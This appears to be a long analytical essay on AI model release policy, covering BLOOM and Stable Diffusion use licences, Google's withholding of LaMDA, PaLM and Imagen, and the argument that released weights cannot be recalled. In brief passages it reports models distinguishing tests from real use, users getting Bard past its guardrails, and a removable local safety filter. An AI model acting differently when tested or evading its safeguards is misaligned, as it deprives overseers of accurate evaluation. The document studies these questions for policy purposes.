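There appears to be no public record of a lawsuit over a breach of BLOOM's or Stable Diffusion's use restrictions. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues wrote in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* (2025) that such clauses had not been "tested in court".

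Developers have few ways of detecting a breach, so the lack of cases does not show that users obey the bans. Existing software can detect whether a program contains a licensed component, but not whether someone is using it to harass people. McDuff and colleagues saw some promise in methods for identifying which model produced a text or picture. They also suggested that the public could report violations, as it does for ordinary open-source software. Large companies may be able to afford such monitoring, but the universities and small teams that often choose these licences usually cannot.

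### Objections from both sides

Supporters of open source objected that the licence is not open enough, because open source lets anyone run software for any purpose and the licence forbids some purposes. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition of open source, summarised a webinar in *Should OpenRAIL licenses be considered OS AI Licenses?*. The participants discussed the proposal to call such models "responsible source" instead.

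The restrictions can also affect harmless work. In *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a discussion page that BigScience opened, a researcher complained about the duty to label machine-written text. The researcher worked on linguistic steganography, which hides secret messages in ordinary-looking sentences, and feared that the duty would affect the whole field.

Other critics thought the licence too weak to prevent harm. Mitchell pointed out that developers give up control when they release their work and that no licence can fully restore it. The Sonar lawyer thought the ban on medical advice would probably affect hospitals and makers of medical devices, because they employ people to check licences. The lawyer expected that the ban on harassment would probably achieve nothing, since serial harassers do not read licences.

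This objection is serious, because the licence then restrains the people who are already the most careful. EleutherAI had made a similar complaint about restricting access. The bans may still be useful. The licence can do little about an anonymous individual, but a company that wants to screen asylum applications with BLOOM could do a great deal of harm, and it can be identified and sued. Mitchell himself thought that a credible legal threat can deter people who have something to lose.

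### How widely the licences spread

Many developers adopted such licences anyway. In September 2022, 209 models on Hugging Face's website had a RAIL-family licence, about 1 per cent of all models with a licence. By January 2024 the number was 41,700, or 24 per cent. McDuff and colleagues interviewed four developers who had chosen one in that period. They wanted to share their work but worried about how others would use it, and one said that writing a licence was beyond the team's expertise. A ready-made licence let them restrict use without drafting the terms themselves.

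By May 2025 the share had fallen to 12.1 per cent of licensed models, although the total was higher than before because the website had grown. Some developers changed their licensing. The Chinese company DeepSeek put use restrictions on its V3 model, then released R1 under the MIT licence, which has none. Stable Diffusion moved from a restricted licence to an open-source one, then back to a restricted one.

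### Who made Stable Diffusion

Several groups made Stable Diffusion, though Stability AI became its public face. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, Patrick Esser of the company Runway and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich led the work. It built on their earlier research on latent diffusion, a method that removes noise from a compressed version of a picture instead of the full picture, which takes much less computation.

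The training pictures came from LAION, a German non-profit association that compiles huge public lists of captioned images from the web. The core of the training data was the part of LAION's largest collection that a program rated as beautiful, based on scores from early testers. Stability AI supplied a cluster of 4,000 A100 processors, which it used for about a month, and its developers contributed ideas. Stability AI also credited EleutherAI's community with unspecified support. Hugging Face hosted the weights for download and helped with the legal and ethical side of the release.

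BigScience had a charter and working groups for making decisions about BLOOM. Stable Diffusion's makers were a looser alliance of companies, academics and volunteers, and they soon argued in public about the release of version 1.5.

### Stability AI's reasons and its business

Stability AI's case for release was mainly about creativity. Emad Mostaque, its chief executive, said in the launch announcement that the company's models would "enable billions to be more creative, happy and communicative". The company also wrote of "democratizing image generation". In a submission to the US Congress, Stability AI (2023) said it aimed to make the technology accessible to everyone and to let workers and firms adapt the models to their own needs.

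Stability AI gave users responsibility for the model along with control over it. *Stable Diffusion Public Release* told them that its ethical and legal use was "your responsibility". In *Stable Safety*, the company also argued that open models aid oversight by letting researchers and authorities "look under the hood". This argument resembles EleutherAI's and Meta's, but it was not prominent in the 2022 announcements.

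OpenAI's DALL-E 2 already let people make pictures on OpenAI's computers, so the promise of creativity for billions does not by itself require releasing weights. With the weights, users can decide for themselves which pictures to make, and developers can build new tools without permission. This freedom from the company's control also extends to users who want to make harmful pictures.

Stability AI also had a commercial interest. In the release post, the company directed readers to DreamStudio, its website for generating images, and promised an API and work with business partners. The software developer Simon Willison remarked in his blog, *22nd August 2022*, that this part was almost hidden in the announcement, and that he could not tell how DreamStudio would charge. Giving away the weights drew attention to a service that Stability AI could sell to people who did not want to run the model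 themselves. The next post on the company's news page announced $101 million in funding.

### The release in August 2022

More than 10,000 testers used Stability AI's hosted version and made about 1.7 million images a day. Around 10 August 2022, the company began giving the weights to researchers who applied for access. ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) reported that just over a thousand researchers had received them and that the model lacked DALL-E 2's filters against pictures of public figures and highly toxic content.

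Before the public release, people on 4chan were using the leaked weights to generate nude images, according to ActuIA, a French news site about AI. Stability AI had already promised a public release, so the leak did not change who would eventually have the model, but it took away the company's chance to cancel the release if the tests or the researchers had found a serious problem.

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion for public download on 22 August, about twelve days after the researchers got access. The company said it had used its test results to prepare a safe release, but independent researchers had too little time to study the model and publish what they found.

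Stability AI supplied a safety classifier with the weights. This program checks finished pictures and removes outputs that, in the company's words, "may not be desired by the model user". The company added that the classifier's settings could be "readily adjusted". Because the filter ran on the user's own machine, the user could turn it off, so it was much better suited to sparing users unwanted pictures than to preventing them from making pictures that harmed others.

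### Similar licences, different hardware

Stable Diffusion's licence is based on BLOOM's. RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* explains that BigScience's text needed only small changes to cover other kinds of model, including image generators. AlphaNeural's *"Attachment A" from Stable Diffusion's original license* reproduces the list of forbidden uses, which is almost the same as BLOOM's but leaves out two items: the ban on impersonation and the duty to disclose that a machine made the content. Both would have been relevant to a program that can make fake photographs. Users still had to obey the bans on harassment and on harmful false information, but the licence did not require them to label a realistic fake that was not meant to hurt anyone.

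The two models differed much more in who could run them. Stable Diffusion needed 6.9 gigabytes of graphics memory, which many gaming computers had in 2022, and produced a picture in a few seconds. BLOOM's weights take up about 50 times that much space and needed data-centre hardware. Anyone could download BLOOM, but most people who wanted to try it had to use an API that Hugging Face offered and controlled.

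This difference affected how well the licence could work. In 2022, the people who could run BLOOM themselves were mostly at companies, universities and public institutions, which have lawyers and reputations to protect. Stable Diffusion's users included many private individuals, and Stability AI relied on the licence to restrict them too, although a licence was least likely to influence people who could make pictures at home without anyone knowing.

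BLOOM's need for expensive hardware was also a temporary barrier. Hugging Face announced on the day of the release that the project would try to compress BLOOM into a smaller version that performed equally well. Stability AI likewise promised versions of Stable Diffusion for more types of computer, including Apple's laptops.

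## Google's decision to withhold LaMDA, PaLM and Imagen

Google had already built LaMDA, PaLM and Imagen when Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in August 2022, but it had not released the weights of any of them. It explained this decision most clearly for Imagen. For the language models, much of the evidence about its motives dates from after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, when executives had to explain why OpenAI, a smaller company, had released a public chatbot before Google did.

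### LaMDA: a recipe for later products

In their January 2022 paper, Thoppilan and colleagues used crowdworkers' marks to make LaMDA's replies safer as well as better. For the safety marks, crowdworkers held a separate set of 8,000 dialogues with LaMDA, and in some of them they deliberately tried to make it break a list of safety rules. The trained system discarded draft replies that scored too low for safety and ranked the others by

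3 · P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

where each P is the model's estimate of the probability that a reply has that quality.

The researchers also trained LaMDA to look things up with a search tool. Raters could then trace 73.2 per cent of its replies about the outside world to a known source. In one trial, LaMDA played the role of Mount Everest to teach people about the mountain. About 30 per cent of its replies contained facts that the raters could not trace.

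Thoppilan and colleagues wrote that the LaMDA they described was not the final version but "just a recipe" for making production-ready versions. Its safety scores were still far below those of human crowdworkers. Most of the people who tried to provoke bad replies found common faults but missed rare ones, which could be severe. The researchers also warned that someone could use such a system to imitate how a particular person talks, and so ruin that person's reputation or spread false information.

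These limits could justify keeping a model private, but Thoppilan and colleagues discussed them as problems to solve in developing a product, and did not compare them with the benefits of giving outsiders the weights.

### PaLM: strong results and no stated reason

Narang and Chowdhery devoted most of their announcement of 4 April 2022 to PaLM's performance. The model beat earlier large models on 28 of 29 English-language tests. It also solved 58 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems with eight worked examples in the prompt. The previous record of 55 per cent was set by a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on 7,500 such problems and connected to a calculator. PaLM could also explain jokes that were not on the web.

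Google published a paper that described the model's training data, summarized its intended uses and analyzed bias in its output. The company did not release the weights, and at first it gave the public no way to use the model.

Narang and Chowdhery did not explain in the announcement why Google was withholding PaLM. They came closest when they wrote that general tests only outline a model's risks and that each use needs its own analysis. They added that researchers were still working on guardrails against malicious use. These are reasons for caution, but the two engineers did not give them as Google's reasons for withholding the model.

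### Imagen: an announced decision with reasons

Saharia and colleagues at Google described Imagen's design and training settings and named the main sources of its training data, which were about 460 million captioned pictures from Google's internal collections and 400 million from a public collection called LAION-400M. They did not release code or a public demo, and they explained why at length.

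Saharia and colleagues worried that Imagen could be misused, for example for harassment and misinformation. They were also concerned about its training data. Google had filtered part of the data to remove pornography and toxic language, but the data also included LAION-400M, where outside researchers had recently found pornographic pictures, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. Saharia and colleagues wrote that this finding contributed to their judgement that Imagen was not yet suitable for public use.

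The last set of reasons for withholding Imagen came from small internal tests of the model. Imagen tended to draw people with lighter skin, and its pictures of people at work tended to follow Western gender stereotypes. It was also worse at drawing people than at drawing other things. When raters had to pick the more realistic of an Imagen picture and a real photograph, they chose Imagen's about 39 per cent of the time. When pictures of people were excluded, the figure rose to about 44 per cent (50 would mean that raters could not tell the difference).

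The decision to withhold Imagen was provisional. The team wrote on the project's website that it would not release the model for public use "without further safeguards in place". The Imagen paper and the website both mention code and a demo, but neither discusses the weights separately. Most of the reasons given concern what ordinary users would see, so they apply to a demo at least as much as to downloadable weights.

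### What outsiders could not check

Because Google withheld the models, other researchers had to take its results on trust. Saharia and colleagues reported that Imagen scored 7.27 on FID, a measure of how much generated pictures differ statistically from real ones (lower is better), against 10.39 for OpenAI's DALL-E 2. They also wrote 200 test prompts, called DrawBench, and found that human raters preferred Imagen's pictures to those of DALL-E 2 and other models. Google could make this comparison partly because OpenAI researchers had let it use samples from DALL-E 2, but outsiders could not try new prompts on Imagen.

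Most researchers also had to rely on Google's papers to learn about the models' faults. Saharia and colleagues described Imagen's bias in words but left thorough measurement to future work. Thoppilan and colleagues printed sample conversations in which LaMDA played Mount Everest and recommended music, and acknowledged that they had "cherry-picked" them. Critics of GPT-3's API had complained that they could study only the model's output, but most researchers could not even generate output from LaMDA, PaLM or Imagen in the months after the papers were published.

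Saharia and colleagues partly accepted the objection. They wrote that the LAION-400M audit showed how valuable such checks are when a developer decides whether a model is safe to use. The auditors could examine that dataset only because LAION had published it. Nobody outside Google could similarly examine the 460 million pictures from the company's internal collections.

The Imagen team proposed exploring a framework for "responsible externalization" that would balance the value of outside auditing against "the risks of unrestricted open-access". The idea resembles Shevlane's structured access. Google could, for example, have let selected researchers send Imagen thousands of prompts and publish what they found. But the team gave the proposal only one sentence, as future work, and did not say who the auditors would be, what they could examine or when the auditing would happen.

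### Earlier refusals to release Meena and LaMDA

Some of LaMDA's developers had wanted Google to release it. The fullest account is *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a March 2023 Wall Street Journal report that Fox Business republished. It is retrospective and relies largely on current and former employees.

LaMDA began as a chatbot called Meena, a side project of the engineer Daniel De Freitas. Google described Meena in a paper in 2020. The team wanted to release the chatbot at least in a limited form, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. According to Gaurav Nemade, a product manager on the project until 2020, Google's leaders refused because the chatbot did not meet the company's 2018 AI principles on safety and fairness.

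De Freitas and his colleague Noam Shazeer kept asking Google to give outside researchers access to the chatbot, to build it into Google's voice assistant and later to put a demo online. Google experimented with LaMDA in the assistant but would not offer a public demo. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, asked the two men to stay but did not promise a release. They left in late 2021 and founded Character, which had opened its own chatbots to the public by the end of 2022.

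The report also includes an account from Blake Lemoine, an engineer whom Google fired in 2022 after he publicly claimed that LaMDA was sentient. Lemoine said Google had considered releasing a version of LaMDA at its annual conference that May but dropped the plan because his claims were causing controversy inside the company. Google said his concerns had no merit.

These witnesses were not neutral, since two of the main figures had left in frustration to start a competitor and Google had dismissed a third. But a Google spokesman confirmed that the company had reviewed the chatbot many times and barred wider releases "for various reasons", so the refusals are well supported. The reasons are harder to establish. Nemade cited safety and fairness. Other people told the Journal that executives also feared for Google's reputation and for search advertising, which brought in most of its parent company's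 revenue of nearly $283 billion in 2022. Some employees remembered Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft had to withdraw in 2016 after users got it to express support for Hitler.

### What executives said after ChatGPT

ChatGPT's success led Google employees to ask their leaders, at a staff meeting in December 2022, whether the company had missed an opportunity. According to 9to5Google (2022), which summarised CNBC's report on the meeting, employees were especially concerned because Google had similar technology of its own. Jeff Dean, the head of AI, agreed that chatbots met a real need. But he said that Google had to move more conservatively than a start-up because it faced much more "reputational risk" if it gave people wrong information, as quoted in Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast*.

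Dean's answer is the best evidence from the time of a motive other than safety, because he was speaking to colleagues and named the risk to the company itself. However, he was also defending a decision that had begun to look like a mistake. In public that month, Google emphasized the risks of the technology instead. *Google SVP Cautions Against Launching AI Products Too Quickly* (Curry, 2022) reported that James Manyika, the company's senior vice president for technology and society, told a conference that these technologies carried "an extraordinary range of risks and challenges".

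Google's reasons for withholding its models came up again in October 2023, during the US government's antitrust case against its search business. Prabhakar Raghavan, who ran search, testified that Google had not thought it responsible to put the technology in front of users because of "concerns about factuality and toxicity". *Google and the government agree that it hid its AI dominance* (Alba and Nylen, 2023) describes the Justice Department's competing claim that Google had held back generative AI to protect its search monopoly. The department pointed to how quickly Google launched its own tools once Microsoft had entered the market.

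Both sides had a strong interest in their version of events. Raghavan was testifying for a company accused of breaking the law. The government needed to show harm to consumers, and deliberately delaying useful technology would have counted as harm.

Pichai gave his account on a podcast on 7 April 2026, nearly four years after the events. PPC Land, a marketing news site, quotes him as saying that LaMDA was in effect the same product as ChatGPT, but that the internal version he saw was "a lot more toxic". He added that Google perhaps had a higher bar for what was good enough to launch, which PPC Land connects with the company's years of measuring the quality of its search results. *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026), a report in the Indian newspaper The Free Press Journal, presents the delay as a decision about safety, but Pichai's quoted words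 are at least as much about product quality.

### Which motives the evidence supports

Concern about product quality is the best-supported explanation for Google's decision. The LaMDA and Imagen teams described serious faults in their 2022 papers, before ChatGPT existed, and Dean, Raghavan and Pichai all later referred to false or toxic output. The executives' statements are too consistent with those papers to be merely an excuse Google made up afterwards.

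The evidence that Google was worried about misuse is narrower. Saharia and colleagues gave misuse as a reason for withholding Imagen, and Thoppilan and colleagues warned about impersonation, but the later explanations for LaMDA were mostly about what the chatbot might tell an innocent user. Both Dean's statement and the Journal's sources support concern about reputation as a motive. This concern overlaps with concern about quality, since a company that answers billions of search queries has more to lose from a confident wrong answer than a start-up does.

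Commercial interest is a plausible motive but harder to prove. Google earned its money from a page of links and advertisements, and a chatbot that answered questions directly could have reduced the need for both. The speed of Google's response to ChatGPT shows that competition mattered. Google told the Journal that it wanted testers to have its new chatbot, Bard, even if it was not perfect, because there was so much excitement about the technology. It had therefore lowered its standard for release within about three months of ChatGPT's launch. This is consistent with the government's theory, but also with the simpler theory that Google had always accepted some risk in exchange for some benefit and suddenly had more to lose by waiting.

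### How far irreversibility explains the decisions

Google did not give the impossibility of recalling weights as a reason in any of these statements, though the Imagen team's phrase about unrestricted access comes nearest. The irreversibility argument could still support part of Google's decision. LaMDA's testers had missed rare faults, and Google's researchers later found abilities in PaLM that they had not reported at its launch. While a model stays on Google's computers, the company can respond to such discoveries. It can also require the use of LaMDA's safety filter, which someone with the weights could leave out.

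The argument that released weights cannot be recalled does not explain why Google refused to offer a demo. A developer can shut down a demo, as Microsoft did with Tay and Meta did with Galactica. The argument also does not explain the reported refusal to let outside researchers try the chatbot, since they could have done so without receiving a copy.

Shutting down a demo stops people from making more fake photographs with it, but those already made can continue to circulate. The embarrassment can last even longer. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay quickly, and people at Google were still citing it years later. A public demo may therefore feel irreversible to a company worried mainly about its reputation, even though the company fully controls the software. This argument is different from the one about weights, and it concerns harm to the developer more than harm to the public.

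Google published the methods behind all three models, and a published method can't be recalled any more than released weights can. EleutherAI had argued that publishing GPT-3's method did most of the damage. On that view, a developer worried about irreversible steps would have hesitated to publish the papers too. Google's choice makes more sense if it believed, as Liang and colleagues did, that few people could rebuild a model from a paper.

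### How long Google held each model back

LaMDA was the first of the three models to reach the public, in a restricted form. Pichai had shown two prerecorded conversations with it in May 2021, in which it spoke as Pluto and as a paper aeroplane. In May 2022 Google introduced AI Test Kitchen, an app with a few limited LaMDA demos, and in August it began admitting small groups of users in the United States. Some outside writers also tried a Google writing tool. One of them, Sloan, found the company's caution sincere and told Fortune (2023) that this was not how "a reckless technologist" behaves.

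Google announced Bard, which ran on LaMDA, on 6 February 2023. In a promotional video, the chatbot made a factual error about the James Webb Space Telescope, and shares in Google's parent company fell sharply, as Fortune (2023) reported. Dean's warning about reputational risk had been correct, but Google still opened Bard to the public in March, about 14 months after the LaMDA paper and 22 months after Pichai's demonstration.

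Google withheld PaLM for about a year. In March 2023 it announced an API for the model, at first for selected developers, and by 6 April it had moved Bard from LaMDA to PaLM. The earlier faults persisted. Fortune (2023) cited a report from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which had found that users could easily get Bard to ignore its guardrails and produce misinformation.

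Google also gradually opened access to Imagen. In November 2022, six months after the paper and three months after the release of Stable Diffusion, Google announced that a very limited version would come to AI Test Kitchen. In May 2023, it began offering Imagen to selected cloud customers. In all three cases, Google moved from no access to controlled access, which let outsiders judge the models' output, but it still withheld the weights and training data.

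### The weights that Google did release

Google was willing to release the weights of some models. In 2022 it published the weights of UL2, a language model with 20 billion parameters, and Flan-T5, a family of models with up to 11 billion. Flan-T5 is an older Google model, T5, with extra training in following instructions. Google's researchers gave PaLM the same kind of training in the same project, but Google did not release the resulting weights.

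Google's decision to release the improved T5 but withhold PaLM does not show whether it was motivated by safety or commercial value, since either motive would have led to the same choice. T5's weights had been public for years, so releasing an improved version added less risk than a first release of PaLM would have. PaLM was also far more capable, and worth more to a company that might build products on it.

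Google has kept to this division since. In February 2024 it released the first of its Gemma models, which anyone can download, while its strongest models, Gemini, remained available only through its own services. It had just released Gemma 4, based on the design of Gemini 3, when Pichai recorded the podcast in April 2026. He told his hosts he was still surprised that a data centre could run for months and produce a single file of weights that "can fit on a USB stick".

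## The argument that released weights can never be recalled

The irreversibility argument starts from how easily people can copy a file of weights. Written out in steps, it runs as follows:

1. Once a developer has released a model's weights, it cannot recall the copies.
2. Tests before release show only a lower bound on what the weights can do.
3. Methods of elicitation improve with time, so people will get more out of the same weights later.
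4. Some of what they find may be harmful.
5. A developer should therefore judge a release by what people could draw out of the weights, and not only by what tests have shown so far.

The conclusion depends on all four claims before it. If a developer could recall copies, it could release a model first and deal with problems later. If tests revealed everything a model could do, the developer would know its capabilities on the day of release. If elicitation methods stopped improving, people would soon stop finding unexpected capabilities, and if no unexpected capability was ever harmful, there would be no need to recall the copies.

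### Why a developer cannot recall copies

A developer can ask a website to take a model down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, notes that this deters many casual users. Determined users can still use a copy that somebody has stored or posted elsewhere. There can be many such copies. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that people download gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025, more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face alone.

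*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) points out that a developer can publish a corrected version of a model but cannot make anyone install it. Someone exploiting a flaw in the old version has a good reason to keep it.

"Never" is still a little too strong. Taking down a model that only a few people had downloaded might remove nearly all access to it, and people gradually stop using old models. But the developer cannot be sure that every copy is gone, and the people who keep a copy after a warning are likely to include those who want the harmful ability.

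Supporters of open release accept that released weights cannot be recalled. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) emphasises the benefits of openness for competition, science and transparency, yet states that releasing weights is irreversible. Its co-authors include Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, Joelle Pineau of Meta and Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, whose organisations were behind three of the 2022 releases. The paper also treats permanence as an advantage, because companies regularly retire their closed models, and researchers who used those models can then no longer repeat their experiments. The two sides therefore disagree about the other premises and about how much irreversibility should matter.

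### What tests before release can establish

A model can have an ability and still fail a test of it, as BLOOM's translations of informal dialogues showed. Test results therefore give only a lower bound on what a model can do.

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) made the most detailed early case for this premise. The team, from the AI company Anthropic, observed that a model's average error falls smoothly as developers add data, computing power and parameters, but particular abilities can appear abruptly. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1 per cent of three-digit additions right, while the 13-billion-parameter version got 8 per cent right and the 175-billion-parameter version 80 per cent.

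This finding is about predicting a large model's abilities from smaller models. Once the large model exists, anyone can test its arithmetic. The irreversibility argument depends on a claim about finished models, which Ganguli and colleagues also made. They wrote that even after training, a model's creators and users may not know most of its capabilities. A language model accepts any text as input, so nobody can test every input, and a whole area of competence may stay unknown until somebody happens to ask about it.

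One of their examples was AI Dungeon, a video game whose makers had fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-play. Players found that the right inputs would get the game to discuss any topic, which in effect gave them general access to GPT-3. The researchers also tested whether language models could predict which criminal defendants would reoffend. They thought nobody should use a language model for this, and chose the task to show how a harmful ability can develop unnoticed as models grow.

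The AI Dungeon case is good evidence that a product built for one purpose can be used for many others. It is weaker evidence about unknown capabilities, because OpenAI already knew that GPT-3 could discuss almost anything. Nobody can measure whether "most" of a model's capabilities are unknown, since that would require counting the undiscovered ones.

Release makes testing harder still, because outsiders can fine-tune the model and connect it to other systems, which can change its behaviour in ways that no test before release could cover. Seger and colleagues concede that nobody can fully verify the safety of a closed model either. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish between a test and real use, so a test can miss a dangerous ability.

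### Why harm may appear years later

Bengio and colleagues report that improvements in AI increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's main training, such as refining it for particular tasks or letting it use more computing power to answer. People who hold old weights can try some of these techniques on those weights. A developer cannot test a model with techniques that nobody has invented yet.

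Harm can also increase without any change in elicitation. Toby Shevlane pointed out that a technology's effects depend on what other technologies exist and how inclined people are to misuse it, both of which can change after release.

However, better elicitation also works on newer models. Someone planning an attack in 2026 would probably choose the best model available, which is unlikely to be one from 2022. Old weights add danger only if they let people do something they could not do as easily by other means, which is the question of marginal risk.

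The evidence was thinnest for the claim that some discoveries will be harmful. Kapoor and colleagues surveyed research on seven kinds of misuse, including disinformation, cyberattacks and biological weapons. They found that most studies had not clearly assessed how much risk open models added beyond that from closed models and existing tools such as web search. Seger and colleagues thought that the models of 2023 were arguably not yet capable enough to cause the most extreme harms, but they expected later ones to be. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) gives the example of a model with the skills of an expert virologist, which could help untrained people make a biological weapon.

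### From OpenAI's API to structured access

OpenAI used the argument in 2020 to explain why it was offering GPT-3 only through an API. It wrote that an API felt safer than an open-source release, "where access cannot be adjusted if it turns out to have harmful applications", because it could not easily predict how people would use the model. OpenAI also gave a commercial reason in the same statement, saying that selling access would help pay for its research.

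OpenAI quoted this statement in its 2024 comment to the US government and added an example of adjusting access. It and Microsoft had stopped state-linked hackers from using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which they could not have done if the hackers had the weights. The example shows that a developer can end access, but not how much harm this prevented, because the hackers may have moved to another model.

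*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) followed in January 2022 with a general theory. Shevlane observed that a trained model is both information people can copy and a tool they can use. A developer can let people use the tool without giving them the information needed to rebuild it. He compared this to a keycard that opens only certain rooms, and to laboratories that make DNA to order but screen the orders first.

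Structured access needs two kinds of control. Controls on use determine who may use a model and for what. Controls on modification and reproduction stop people from getting around those limits, for example by retraining the model to add a capability its developer deliberately left out.

Shevlane also explained why publishing only part of a model does not solve the problem. Microsoft researchers worried about the offensive replies of their chatbot DialoGPT, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Some users could not produce any text, while others found substitute code online and could use everything. Shevlane concluded that any amount of information that is enough for a model's good uses is also enough for its bad ones. He added that developers cannot take back information they have released, and that recipients may pass it on. If the model is in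 the cloud, the developer can still withdraw an ability that turns out to be harmful.

Critics object that structured access gives AI companies too much power. Shevlane answered that the companies need not decide who gets access. They could leave the decision to other bodies, or governments could regulate it. He also suggested letting academic researchers run interpretability tests on a private model remotely, which would meet part of EleutherAI's demand for access. But he acknowledged that structured access was still immature.

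### Later statements of the argument

In their May 2022 essay, Liang and colleagues urged developers to make decisions "not based on what exists but what could exist in the future". They were thinking mainly of more powerful future models, less of undiscovered abilities in existing ones. Their point therefore supports careful rules for release more than withholding any particular model.

They proposed widening access in stages, each with conditions such as a minimum time for study and a safety standard that the model must meet. A review board would help decide who got access. At least three reviewers, including the developer, would assess each research proposal and the kind of access it required. The developer would have the final say, but everyone could see when it had ignored the board's advice.

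In 2023, Seger and colleagues wrote that release has no "undo" function and recommended withholding some highly capable models, "at least initially", because releasing them would be too risky. They also explained why open-source software is a poor guide to releasing models. When volunteers find a flaw in ordinary software, somebody writes a correction and most users install it. Flaws in an AI model take more time and money to find and are often difficult to correct, and a correction may not reach everyone who has built something on the model, so openness helps defenders less.

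By 2026, mainstream advice to governments included the premise that released weights cannot be recalled. The report by Bengio and colleagues, for which more than 30 countries and international organisations had nominated advisers, states it without qualification. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) uses the phrase "irreversibility dilemma" and concludes that everything a developer does before release matters more as a result.

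### The economics of irreversible choice

Economists had analysed such decisions long before. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area before anyone knows what it will be worth undeveloped. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, restated their result in a simple two-period model.

Some invented numbers show how it works. Suppose that building now brings a certain gain of 10. In the second period the development will bring a further gain of 40 with probability 0.75, or a loss of 60 with probability 0.25. The owner will find out which before the second period begins. The expected value of building now is

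10 + 0.75 · 40 − 0.25 · 60 = 25

An owner who waits can choose to build only if the news is good, which is worth 0.75 · 40 = 30, so waiting is better. An owner who overlooked the chance to learn would assume that waiting meant building in the second period whatever the news. That has an expected value of only 15, so this owner would build at once. The difference between 30 and 15 is the quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

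In this model, the owner should wait when the expected loss from bad news (here 0.25 · 60 = 15) is greater than the gain from building in the first period. If that gain were 20 instead of 10, the owner should build at once, even though the decision is irreversible.

The result also depends on how people learn. Fisher and Hanemann distinguished information that people can get without developing the area from information that only development produces. Biologists can study the medicinal value of plants without building anything, but an oil company may have to drill off the California coast to find out whether oil is there. If people can learn only by developing, the case for some development is stronger.

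EleutherAI and Meta were in effect making this second kind of claim when they argued that outsiders need the weights to discover a model's flaws. Fisher and Hanemann would ask how much development is needed to learn. An oil company can drill a few exploratory wells without opening a whole field, and a developer may similarly learn a great deal by giving weights to selected researchers, as Meta did with OPT-175B. The need to learn is a better argument for research access than for public download, although the public may try things that no approved researcher would think of.

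### An invented example over two periods

A similar calculation can compare an open-weight release with an API. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose that an open release brings society a benefit B in each of two periods, and that an API brings a smaller benefit A. With probability p, somebody discovers a harmful use of the model before the second period, and this use would cause a loss L. A developer with an API then ends access. This prevents a share e of the loss, unless an equivalent open model exists, which has probability r. The expected values are

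Open release: 2B − pL

API: (2 − p)A − pL · [1 − e(1 − r)]

The API is better when

p · L · e · (1 − r) > 2B − (2 − p)A

The left side is the expected harm that ending access prevents, and the right side is the benefit people give up by not having the weights. With B = 10, A = 6 and p = 0.05, the right side is 8.3. Of this, 8 is the benefit lost over two periods because an API provides less benefit than the weights, and 0.3 is the expected loss from having to shut the API down.

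The developer could also start with an API and release the weights in the second period if nobody has discovered a harmful use. That reduces the benefit forgone to (1 + p)B − A, or 4.5. With e = 0.8, the loss has to exceed the following amounts before each kind of caution is better than immediate release:

| Probability r of an equivalent open model | API in both periods | API first, then release |
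|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 259 | 141 |
| 0.5 | 415 | 225 |
| 0.9 | 2,075 | 1,125 |

If other developers are unlikely to release something similar, a permanent API is worthwhile once the possible loss exceeds about 26 times the benefit of one period of open release. If an equivalent is almost certain to appear, the loss must be more than 200 times that benefit. Two people who agree that weights cannot be recalled, and agree about the danger, can therefore still disagree about release because they differ on how likely other developers are to release an equivalent.

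The last column overstates the benefit of waiting. In the example, every harmful use is discovered before the second period, so a model with no known harmful uses by then is safe to release. But if elicitation keeps improving, as the irreversibility argument assumes, one period without harm is much weaker evidence that a model is safe.

### What the example leaves out

The example ignores defences that people discover because they have the weights. Suppose that such defences would prevent a share d of the loss after an open release, and that nobody would find them through an API. The left side of the condition then becomes

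p · L · [e(1 − r) − d]

When r is 0.9, e(1 − r) is 0.08, so the API is never better if openness prevents at least 8 per cent of the loss, however large L is. When r is 0.2, openness would have to prevent at least 64 per cent. EleutherAI's belief in studying attacks and developing defences is a claim about d, and its belief that others would build such models anyway is a claim about r.

The example also assumes that the developer notices the harmful use and acts. A company that earns money from an API has a reason to hesitate before ending access. If it would not do so in practice, e is zero and the ability to end access has no value.

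A single value for r also hides differences between people. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, modelled well-resourced attackers, opportunistic misusers and defenders as finding substitutes at different speeds. A state may be able to steal a model or build its own, while a small team that maintains public software may have neither option. In Commey's illustrative starting case, well-resourced attackers take about 1.05 years on average to get a substitute and defenders take about 1.43 years, so withholding gives the attackers an advantage. Opportunistic misusers have hardly any substitutes, so they gain the most from release.

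Commey subtracted a one-off penalty for losses that persist because copies cannot be recalled, and counted ordinary misuse separately. He then compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with removable safeguards did best in 43.6 per cent of the combinations, early access for defenders followed by public release in 31.3 per cent, permanent control in 18.3 per cent, and open weights with minimal restrictions in 6.8 per cent. When Commey allowed a wider range of assumptions, the share for permanent control rose to 32.3 per cent. These shares are not probabilities that a policy is right, but they do show that including a penalty for irreversibility does not by itself determine which policy does best.

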